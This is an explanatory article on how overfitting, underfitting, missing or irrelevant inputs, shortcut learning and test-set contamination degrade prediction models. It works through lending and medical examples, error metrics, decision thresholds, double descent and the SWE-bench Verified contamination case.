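# Overfitting, underfitting and model drift: how they degrade AI decisions and what human review can catch

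## How a prediction model is trained and how its output becomes a decision

A prediction model is a rule, learned from past cases, that turns information about a new case into a prediction. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate whether a tumour is malignant. Lending is one of the most common settings. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) ranks credit risk modelling second among the risk and compliance uses of artificial intelligence (AI), at 54%, behind fraud detection at 58%.

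A model can produce wrong decisions even when the software has no faults. It may overfit, learning chance patterns in its training sample that do not hold for new cases. It may underfit, missing a real pattern because it is too simple or was trained too little. Its inputs may lack information that the outcome depends on. After deployment, it may lose accuracy as the world changes, which is called model drift. A system may also do exactly what its builders specified when the specification was poor. Many organisations rely on human review, in which a person checks the output, to catch these errors.

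### Learning from past cases

To build a model, a lender starts with old loans whose outcome it knows. Each loan has inputs, such as the borrower's income, existing debts and years in the job, and a label, in this case "repaid" or "defaulted". Training means searching for a rule that predicts the labels from the inputs with as little error as possible.

The rule contains adjustable numbers, or weights. Logistic regression is one of the simplest and most widely used methods. The computer multiplies each input by its weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a sum *z*. It converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose the only input is the share of income that goes to debt payments, with a weight of 4 and a constant of −3. For an applicant who spends 20% of income on debt payments, *z* is −2.2 and the predicted probability of default is 10%. At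 60% of income, *z* is −0.6 and the prediction is 35%.

A loss function measures how bad each prediction was. Log loss, a common choice, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the first applicant defaulted, the loss is −ln(0.10), or 2.30; a model that had predicted 90% would have had a loss of 0.11. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over the training cases. One small correction after this default (with a step size of 0.1) moves the constant from −3 to −2.91 and the weight from 4 to 4.018, which raises the prediction for the same applicant from 10.0% to 10.8%. The computer repeats this many times over the whole sample. Larger models have far more weights, and some methods build trees of yes-or-no questions instead, but all are trained to have a low loss on past cases.

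Practitioners train models to minimise log loss or squared error rather than the number of wrong decisions, largely because these losses respond smoothly to every change in a weight, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number of errors the same, so that number doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Neither loss includes what a bad loan costs, so that has to be taken into account later.

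### The test set and the assumption behind it

A low error rate on the training cases does not by itself show that a model will generalise, meaning do well on cases it has not seen, because a model that had memorised every old loan would also achieve it. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases back to test the model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The training error is the error rate on the cases the model learned from, and the test error is the rate on the cases kept back.

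The test error is an unbiased estimate only if the test cases played no part in building the model. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching text from a French computer science laboratory, applies this condition to tuning settings as well as to training. A developer who tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test result has used the test set to choose a model, so that result will tend to make the model look more accurate than it is. The number of test cases also matters. If a model gets 12% of 2,000 test cases wrong, chance alone leaves a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way.

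Even a large, untouched test set supports conclusions about future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A distribution here is how often each combination of inputs and outcomes occurs in a population. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, counts the same-distribution requirement among the most fundamental assumptions in nearly all machine learning research. A random split makes it true of the training and test sets, because both come from the same data, but nothing guarantees it for next year's applicants. A lender may violate it from the first day, because it knows the outcomes only of people it has lent to, while the model will have to assess everyone who applies.

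### From a score to a yes or a no

The model outputs a score, usually a probability. People should take that probability at face value only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model gives each applicant in a large group a 10% chance of default, about 10% of them will default.

A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examine ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data on 894 women, a randomly chosen malignant case scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 91% of the time. But the probabilities were too low on average, with 23% more malignant tumours than they implied. Dividing every probability by 100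 would leave the ranking unchanged, but a doctor who acted on the results would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

The lender turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold. It declines every applicant whose predicted probability of default is at or above the threshold and approves the rest. The right threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of default, *D* the loss on a loan that goes bad and *G* the profit on a loan that the borrower repays. Approving the applicant risks an expected loss of *p* × *D*, while declining gives up an expected profit of (1 − *p*) × *G*. Declining therefore costs less when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *D*).

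If a default costs five times as much as a good loan earns, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. The lender should then turn away some applicants who would very probably repay. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where a bank can reasonably refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate. The threshold is 50% only when both mistakes cost the same, yet much software uses 50% by default.

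*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example in the documentation of the free software library scikit-learn, illustrates how much the choice of threshold can matter. It uses 1,000 German credit records, 300 of them bad, and assigns a penalty of five units to each bad loan approved and one to each good loan refused. With the threshold at 50%, the model's mistakes on the test set added up to 232 units. A better threshold was then sought by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and uses each in turn as a small test set. This search selected a threshold of 2%, which reduced the total penalty on the test set to 134 units.

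The 2% threshold is far below the theoretical 17%. The formula holds for calibrated probabilities, so the gap suggests that this model's probabilities were not calibrated, though some of the gap may be noise because there were so few records. When the developers instead searched for a threshold on the loans used to train the model, they got 28%, and a wide range of thresholds appeared to cost almost nothing, which is falsely reassuring in the same way that training error is.

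No formula can determine how serious each kind of error is. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that a threshold of 10% is commonly recommended, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries, asked what threshold they would find reasonable, gave answers from 5% to 40%.

### Counting the errors: a lender with 10,000 applications

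A hypothetical lender screens 10,000 applications a month, of which 1,000 would end in default. Its model declines 700 of those 1,000, as well as 900 applicants who would have repaid. By convention, the "positive" outcome is the one the model is meant to detect, here default, so a false positive is a declined applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults.

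| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 700 (true positives) | 900 (false positives) | 1,600 |
| Approved | 300 (false negatives) | 8,100 (true negatives) | 8,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The model makes 1,200 errors, an error rate of 12%. Three other measures describe it more closely:

- Sensitivity is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model declines: 700 of 1,000, or 70%.
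- Specificity is the share of good applicants whom it approves: 8,100 of 9,000, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of declined applicants who would in fact have defaulted: 700 of 1,600, or 44%.

The last figure means that most of the applicants the model declines would have repaid, even though it approves nine in ten good applicants. This happens because good applicants outnumber bad ones nine to one, so a tenth of the good applicants is more people than seven tenths of the bad ones. For someone who handles declined applications, precision is more useful than sensitivity or specificity because it starts from the model's output, which that person can see, rather than from the outcome, which nobody knows yet. A real lender could not fill in the top row of the table, because it never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid.

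*Avoiding Common Pitfalls* (2026), an online guide to machine learning, recommends comparing any model with a baseline that always predicts the most common outcome. For this lender, the baseline would approve everyone and make 1,000 errors, all of them defaults, for an error rate of 10%. The lender's model has an error rate of 12%, so judged by accuracy alone, the lender would do better without it.

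Few lenders would agree, because the two kinds of error don't cost the same. Accuracy weights them equally, as Flores and colleagues show formally. If a default costs five units and a lost good customer costs one, the model's errors cost 900 + 5 × 300 = 2,400 units a month, compared with 5,000 for approving everybody. The model is cheaper when a default costs more than about 1.3 times the profit on a good loan (900 good customers refused divided by 700 defaults avoided). Below that ratio, approving everybody is the better policy.

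Elkan criticised the cost table supplied with the German credit data because it assigns no cost to declining a bad customer and a cost of one unit to declining a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The error does not affect comparisons between policies for a fixed set of applicants, since both ways of counting give the same difference. In cash terms, the invented lender earns 6,600 units with its model and 4,000 without, which is again a difference of 2,600. However, the error can distort comparisons between different sets of applicants. In Elkan's example, one bank has one customer of each of the four types and loses 4 units, while another has four customers who all repay and gains 4 units. The true difference is 8 units, but the faulty table gives 6.

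Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is a popular alternative, and *Avoiding Common Pitfalls* prefers it when one outcome is much rarer than the other. It gives the lender's model 80% and the approve-everybody policy 50%, a more sensible ranking. But it weights the two errors by how common the outcomes are, and Van Calster and colleagues object that such weights almost never match the real stakes in medicine. They also found a problem with plain accuracy, which fell at the 10% threshold when they corrected ADNEX's probabilities to agree better with the observed frequencies. It makes more sense to state openly how serious each error is and compare policies on that basis.

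Common practice differs from this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure both at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for more than a single overall figure. In its audit guidance *Statistical accuracy*, now under review after a change in the law, the ICO expects organisations to write down target accuracy rates and tolerances for error, monitor false acceptances and false rejections, and test a system on new data before it goes live. For the invented lender, the false acceptances are the 300 bad loans approved and the false rejections are the 900 good applicants declined.

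An overall error rate also averages over groups with very different error rates. Of the lender's 10,000 applicants, 8,000 are salaried, and the model gets 10% of them wrong, or 800. The other 2,000 are self-employed, and the model gets 20% of them wrong, or 400. The total is still 1,200 errors, or 12%, but a self-employed applicant is twice as likely as a salaried one to receive a wrong decision.

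## Overfitting and underfitting

A model overfits when it learns patterns that are peculiar to its training sample. If all four dentists among a lender's past borrowers defaulted, a flexible model can learn to predict default for dentists, which lowers its training error but makes its predictions for future dentists worse. A model underfits when it misses a real pattern, as a model that uses only income would if default depends on how income compares with debt.

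A model overfits if the developer could have trained another model with a higher error on the training data but a lower error on new cases. It underfits if a more flexible or longer-trained model would have a lower error on both the training data and new cases.

### Bias, variance and noise

The standard account of overfitting and underfitting splits a model's expected squared error into three parts. Suppose the lender wants to predict a number, such as the profit or loss on a loan. The outcome for an applicant with inputs *x* is *y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*, where *f*(*x*) is the average outcome among all applicants with those inputs. The noise *ε* is the individual applicant's departure from that average, with mean zero and variance *σ*².

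The model's prediction *h*(*x*) depends on which past loans happened to be in the training sample. If the lender could draw many samples of the same size and train a model on each, the predictions for this applicant would scatter around some average *m*(*x*). The error is then a sum of three pieces:

*y* − *h*(*x*) = *ε* + [*f*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)] + [*m*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)]

Now square both sides and average over all training samples and outcomes. The products of different pieces average to zero, because *ε* has mean zero and is independent of the training sample, and because *m*(*x*) is by definition the average of *h*(*x*). Only the squares remain:

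expected squared error = *σ*² + [*f*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)]² + average of [*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)]²

These terms are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. No model that uses the same inputs can reduce the noise. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions from all possible training samples, and it is large when a model is too rigid to follow *f*. Variance measures how much the prediction depends on the particular sample. The avoidable error of an underfitted model comes mostly from bias, while that of an overfitted model comes mostly from variance.

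The same algebra applies to defaults if the lender codes a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. Then *f*(*x*) is the true probability of default, and the noise variance is *f*(*x*) × (1 − *f*(*x*)), or 0.09 for an applicant with a 10% risk. The split does not apply to the final lending decision, where an error in the score matters only if it moves the applicant across the threshold. If the threshold is 17%, a little variance can reverse the decision for an applicant whose true risk is 16%, but not for one whose true risk is 2%.

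### A worked example: averaging the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour model predicts an applicant's outcome by averaging the outcomes of the *k* past borrowers whose inputs are most similar. If the noise variance is 1, an average of *k* independent outcomes has variance 1/*k*. Bias usually moves the other way, because a larger *k* brings in borrowers who resemble the applicant less. The squared biases in this table are illustrative:

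| *k* | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error on new cases | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.20 | about 1.00 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.92 | about 1.88 |

The model with *k* = 10 does best on new cases, but the model with *k* = 1 has the lowest training error. Each past borrower is their own nearest neighbour, so with *k* = 1 the model simply repeats the known outcome. With a larger *k*, a borrower's own outcome still makes up 1/*k* of the prediction, which reduces the noise in the training error from 1 to 1 − 1/*k*. (The last column assumes that the bias is about the same for training cases as for new ones.)

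A new applicant has no exact match among past borrowers, so even a nearest-neighbour model with *k* = 1 has some bias. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that the lack of a close match is the main source of such a model's bias on new inputs. Much classical reasoning is instead about predicting new outcomes for the same inputs as in training, where the bias at *k* = 1 is zero. The rule that more flexibility means less bias is therefore less reliable for new applicants than textbooks suggest.

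If *k* equals the sample size *n*, every applicant gets the same prediction, the average of all past outcomes. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, propose measuring complexity by how differently a model represents different inputs. For nearest neighbours, this measure is 1 − (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), which falls from 1 at *k* = 1 to 0 at *k* = *n*.

### Telling the two conditions apart

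The test errors for *k* = 1 and *k* = 50 are similar, at 2.02 and 1.92, but the training errors are very different, at 0 and 1.88. *Avoiding Common Pitfalls* draws the general rule that a low training error with a high test error indicates overfitting, while high values of both indicate underfitting.

Whether a training error is high depends on the noise in the data. The best model in the table has a training error of 1.00, which would look poor to a developer who didn't know that 1 was the floor. Developers rarely know how much noise there is, but they can try a more flexible model. If its test error is lower, the original model was underfitting. If no added flexibility helps, the remaining error may be noise, or the inputs may lack information, a problem the next section covers.

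Developers can also check by retraining the model on growing fractions of the data. If the test error is still falling when they reach the full sample, variance is probably a large part of that error and more data should help. If training and test error have already met at a high level, more data of the same kind will change little.

### What the remedies do to each term

Cross-validation estimates the error on new cases for each candidate setting, so that the developer can choose between them. It does not directly reduce any of the three terms. A lender with 10,000 past loans could split them into five equal parts and, in each of five rounds, train the model on 8,000 loans and test it on the other 2,000. In the example above, the lender would average the five results for each *k* and choose *k* = 10. The ICO lists cross-validation among its options for limiting overfitting.

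Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, commonly a constant times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty pulls predictions towards the average, which lowers variance but adds bias. Suppose an unpenalised model estimates how far an applicant's expected outcome lies from the average, with no bias and a variance of 1, and a penalty then halves every estimate. The variance falls to 0.25. For an applicant whose true distance from the average is 1, the halved estimate is on average 0.5 too small, so the squared bias is 0.25 and the squared error, excluding noise, falls from 1 to 0.5. For an applicant at a distance of 3, the squared bias is 2.25 and the squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. A penalty can therefore improve predictions for most applicants while making them worse for unusual ones.

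Early stopping ends training when the error on cases held out from training stops falling. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Stopping too early causes underfitting.

More data mainly reduces variance. In a model with a fixed, modest number of weights, doubling the sample roughly halves the variance. More data also reduces bias in a nearest-neighbour model, because the model can find closer matches. But a model that is too rigid stays biased however many cases the lender collects. Reducing that bias requires a richer model, a weaker penalty or longer training.

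Reducing either bias or variance does not necessarily increase the other. For example, averaging the predictions of several models lowers variance and leaves bias roughly unchanged. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "bias-variance trade-off" a misnomer for this reason.

### What each condition does to the people assessed

Overfitting makes decisions erratic. Suppose two lenders train nearest-neighbour models on separate samples from the same population. If *k* = 1, each model bases its prediction for an applicant on a single earlier borrower, whose outcome was partly luck. The two lenders' predictions for the same applicant then typically differ by about 1.4 units, compared with 0.2 if *k* = 50 (the square root of 2/*k*).

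Overfitting most affects people unlike the training sample, because the model has few similar cases over which chance patterns could average out. The ICO describes overfitting as giving too much weight to specific features of the training data, which can affect a person who does not resemble the people in it. It suggests monitoring precision and recall (also called sensitivity) to detect overfitting. A drop in either compared with training can result from overfitting or from changes after deployment. A test set from the same period as the training data helps to separate the two causes.

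An underfitted model can give the same prediction for people whose risks differ. Suppose that half of the applicants with irregular incomes have savings and a 5% risk of default, while the other half have no savings and a 25% risk. A model too simple to use this difference estimates a 15% risk for all of them. A lender that refuses applicants above 17% would then approve everyone, including those at 25%, while one that refuses applicants above 12% would refuse everyone, including those at 5%. These errors recur whenever the lender retrains the same kind of model, so stable decisions are not evidence that the model is right.

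### Double descent: when larger models improve again

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model becomes more flexible. It first falls because bias shrinks, then rises because variance grows. One standard textbook warns that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". But large neural networks, which may have millions of weights or more, often reach zero training error and still predict new cases well. They can do so even when some of the training labels are wrong.

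Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, followed the curve past the point where training error reaches zero and found that test error can fall a second time, a pattern they called double descent. In one experiment, they trained models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of features. Each feature was a random transformation of the image, and the model weighted the features and added them up. Test error followed the U-shape until the number of features approached 10,000. At 10,000 features, one per image, the model could just fit every training case but could not predict new ones. With still more features, its test error fell below the lowest point of the U.

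A straight line shows why the peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit the data. A line has two adjustable numbers, so exactly one line passes through two given points. If the points lie 0.1 apart horizontally and noise pushes one outcome up by 1 and the other down by 1, the slope is wrong by 20. A model with many more adjustable numbers than data points has many perfect fits, and some are much smoother. Belkin and colleagues always chose the one with the smallest weights. In their illustration with ten data points, a measure of the weights' overall size was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the second curve was visibly smoother.

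The U-shape still describes many models. A lender's model with 20 weights fitted to 50,000 loans is far below the threshold. Some large networks of the time were also far below it. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a model might need a billion weights to perfectly fit ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, and many ImageNet models had fewer weights than that.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in larger image classifiers and in translation models. The researchers defined a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of cases on which it reaches close to zero training error. They hypothesized that added complexity helps when this number is well below or well above the sample size, and may help or hurt when the two are close. Wrong labels made the peak in test error higher, though it sometimes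 appeared without them.

Training time counts towards complexity under this definition, and the test error of some large networks fell, rose and fell again as training continued. Nakkiran and colleagues concluded that early stopping helps only in the fairly narrow range of models that can barely fit their data. More data can also hurt in that range, because it moves the threshold to larger models. For some sizes of translation model, 18,000 training sentences gave worse results than 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed the same effect in one of the simplest models in statistics. The general hypothesis is harder to test because it doesn't define how far above or below the sample size a model's complexity must be.

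### When a perfect fit to noisy data is harmless

A model can sometimes fit even the noise in its training data and still predict almost as well as possible, which researchers call benign overfitting. Double descent describes the shape of a curve but doesn't explain when this happens. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) answers that question for linear models with more weights than cases, again using the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

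"Benign overfitting in linear regression" separates the important combinations of inputs, which vary a lot between cases, from the minor ones, which vary little. Let *k*\* be the number of important combinations, *n* the sample size and *R* the effective number of minor ones. Apart from constant factors, the extra error due to noise is *σ*² × (*k*\*/*n* + *n*/*R*). With 1,000 cases, 10 important combinations and 100,000 equally minor ones, the sum in brackets is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With only 2,000 minor ones, it is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Overfitting is benign in the first case because the fit spreads the noise over many combinations that hardly affect predictions. The minor combinations' total variation must also be small enough not to distort the real pattern.

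These conditions are demanding, and the result depends on the linear model being correct. Shamir (2022) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* that when the true relationship is not linear, this kind of perfect fit generally fails to approach the best linear prediction, even with unlimited data. A lender has little reason to expect default to be a linear function of the model's inputs, so the theorem does not justify ignoring overfitting.

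### Recent explanations and disagreements

Wilson argues that neither phenomenon is mysterious or specific to neural networks, and traces double descent back to at least 1989. On this view, a model can be arbitrarily flexible if it also favours simple solutions without ruling out complex ones. Wilson tested this on three artificial problems by fitting a 15th-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on the higher powers. At every sample size, it did as well as or better than both a 2nd-degree polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-degree one.

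Wilson also points to mathematical guarantees that a model's expected error is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the size of the file needed to store the trained model. Large networks often compress well, so these guarantees can be useful despite the networks' many weights. For one network with millions of weights, the guaranteed maximum error on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, was 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

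If larger networks learn simpler rules, the number of weights may be a poor measure of complexity. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) estimated how many parameters a network effectively uses on test cases. Their estimate fell as the network grew beyond the threshold. Curth and colleagues had earlier argued that double descent is an artefact of counting parameters and disappears under a better measure.

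Allerbo and Schön object that the measure in that earlier work is implicitly based on the error on new cases, so it could never show a double descent. With their own measure, the second descent remained for random features and for random forests, which average many decision trees, but vanished for neural networks. They also found a flaw in the original experiment with networks on handwritten digits. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues had started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, but above it they used random starting weights. The second descent began exactly at this switch. However, Allerbo and Schön's result for networks depends on their choice to average complexity over training and give more weight to the steps that reduced the loss most.

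Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, consider double descent in modern networks still poorly understood. In one test, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels. The best possible prediction is then 10% for each of the ten classes, which gives a log loss of 2.30. Near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.66, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of under 0.02%. Averaging predictions over many plausible settings of the weights reduced the loss to 2.30.

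The comparison suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one fitted model, as variance does in the classical account. The supporting theorem assumes ideal sampling of the weights, which the experiments could only approximate. Averaging 16 conventionally trained networks did not remove the peak when the labels were random.

Overfitting is harmful in diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that the test loss begins to rise when the number of weights is about equal to the number of training images. The loss peaks only in much larger networks, because training uses each image with many patterns of added noise, typically about 2,000. Beyond the peak, variance falls but bias keeps growing, because the rule that best fits the training data reproduces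 the training images. In experiments on photographs of faces, large networks with early stopping still did better than networks of any size without it.

Researchers also disagree about how much double descent matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that suitable regularisation usually removes it, and note that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Either way, a developer still needs a test set to find out whether a model generalises.

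### Overfitting to the test

A developer who tests twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best result overfits to the test set, even without training on it. Suppose a lender tests twenty versions on the same 2,000 cases, and each has a true error rate of 12%. Chance gives each result a standard deviation of 0.73 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best version would have a measured error rate of about 10.6% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. The lender can avoid it by choosing a version through cross-validation and using the test set only once, at the end.

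Whole research fields have reused their test sets in this way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the consequences for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They repeated the original procedures for collecting and labelling images to build new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and chance could account for only about one point of that drop.

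The drop in accuracy did not fit the pattern expected from reuse of the old test sets. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images from their pool, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. The models in that study are now old, but the result still shows that small differences in how people select cases can change a measured error rate more than years of test reuse.

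Test items can also leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then have memorised the answers, so neither a low test error nor a small gap between training and test error shows that it can generalise. Large language models are especially prone to this because developers train them on huge amounts of public text and code.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, became a standard measure of coding ability after its release in August 2024. In each task, a model must fix a real problem in one of 12 public software projects, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the set, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

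Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the full set, which suggests that a model working only from the descriptions could score little more than 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

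To look for contamination, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training, so higher scores partly measured exposure to the test. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

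Contamination can happen in a lender's own records too. If the lender splits its loans at random, a borrower with several loans may appear in both the training set and the test set. A flexible model can then match the borrower's test loan to the training loan through an unusual combination of inputs and predict the same outcome. Keeping all of a borrower's loans in the same set prevents this.

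## Inadequate and irrelevant inputs

A model with the right flexibility can still make many errors if its inputs are poor. An input that the outcome depends on may be missing. An input may be irrelevant and add only noise. An input may predict the outcome in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere, which researchers call shortcut learning. Old records may also contain information that nobody has when the decision is made, which is called leakage. People often confuse these four problems, but they show different signs.

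| Condition | Test error on old records | Error in use | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | High | About as high | Collecting the input |
| Irrelevant input | Slightly raised | About the same | Removing the input, or more data |
| Shortcut | Low | High wherever the shortcut fails | Data in which the shortcut and the outcome come apart |
| Leakage | Low, often implausibly so | High from the first day | Removing whatever people record after the decision |

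### Missing inputs

Suppose the applicants with irregular incomes in the earlier example number 1,000 a month. Half have savings and a 5% risk of default, and half have no savings and a 25% risk. If the lender never asks about savings, and nothing else on the form indicates who has them, even the most flexible model will estimate a 15% risk for every applicant in this group, just as the underfitted model did.

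The noise in a prediction problem therefore depends on which inputs the lender collects. At a 15% risk, the variance of the outcome is 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275. If the lender knew who had savings, the average variance would be (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75)/2, or 0.1175. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two true risks around their average. More records of the same kind can't remove this extra variance, because they contain nothing that separates the two groups.

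A default costs the lender five units, a lost good customer costs one, and the lender declines applicants whose risk of default is above 17%. Without knowing about savings, it approves all 1,000 applicants and expects 150 defaults, which cost 750 units. If it knew about savings, it would decline the 500 applicants without them and lose 375 good customers. It would expect 25 defaults among the rest, for a total cost of 500 units. Asking about savings is therefore worth up to 250 units a month. To find out whether a question is worth adding, the lender can collect answers from a sample of borrowers and check whether the test error falls when a model uses them.

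An input can also be missing for just one applicant, and much software then fills the gap with the average. The simple logistic model has a weight of 4 on the share of income that goes to debt payments and a constant of −3. If an applicant leaves that question blank and the software fills in an average of 30%, the model predicts a risk of 14% and the lender approves the loan. If the true share is 60%, the model would have predicted 35% from the correct input and the lender would have declined. Someone who sees only the 14% cannot tell that it is based on an average instead of the applicant's own answer.

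A blank answer can itself be informative, since people with heavy debts may be more likely to skip the question. Developers sometimes add an input that records whether the answer was blank. This helps only as long as people keep leaving blanks for the same reasons.

### Irrelevant inputs

If the lender adds the day of the month on which each person applied, training will almost never give that input a weight of exactly zero, because some days will have more defaults by chance. In a linear model trained on *n* cases, the extra variance from each useless input adds roughly *σ*²/*n* to the expected squared error, where *σ*² is the noise variance. With 1,000 loans, a hundred useless inputs add about a tenth of the noise variance.

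Irrelevant inputs harm nearest-neighbour models more. Suppose one input matters and twenty do not, and all are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the one that matters then contributes only a twenty-first of the squared distance between two applicants, so the "most similar" past borrowers are hardly similar on that input.

Picking out the inputs that look useful does not solve the problem if the developer uses the same data to pick them and to judge the result. Freedman (1983), in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*, filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers and treated one column as the outcome. Fifteen of the other 50 passed a lenient test of relevance. In a new model with only those 15, six passed the usual 5% significance test, and the model appeared to explain 36% of the variation in the outcome when it actually explained none. Testing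 the model on new cases would have exposed the mistake at once, which makes irrelevant inputs one of the easier faults to find.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is harder to find because it also works on the test set. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied such models using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

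The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on images from those two institutions that were not used in training, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The hospital an image came from strongly predicted whether it was labelled as pneumonia. Another network could tell NIH images from Mount Sinai images more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Differences in patients or labelling could also explain a drop in Indiana, so Zech and colleagues tested the hospital's effect directly. They drew training samples in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of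 them. The tenfold difference improved results on held-back images from the same hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. The networks had learned something about pneumonia, since their AUC of 0.815 in Indiana is well above chance, but part of their measured accuracy came from recognising the hospital.

In shortcut learning, unlike overfitting, the model relies on a pattern that holds beyond the training sample, in other data from the same sources. Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia more often, so the link between hospital and pneumonia held in every random split of the data, and more images from the same two hospitals would only have confirmed it.

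The COVID-19 pandemic made shortcuts even more likely. Developers in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. Anything that differed between the collections, such as technicians' lettering at the edge of an image, then predicted the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) estimated which features of an image influenced the output and found that the networks relied on such confounding factors rather than on signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals.

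Testing a model at another hospital is the standard safeguard, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that this isn't sufficient, because a shortcut may work there too. Researchers can also examine the data before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes models that each detect one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, the data contain that shortcut, but the method can't find shortcuts that nobody has thought of. COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, had both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither.

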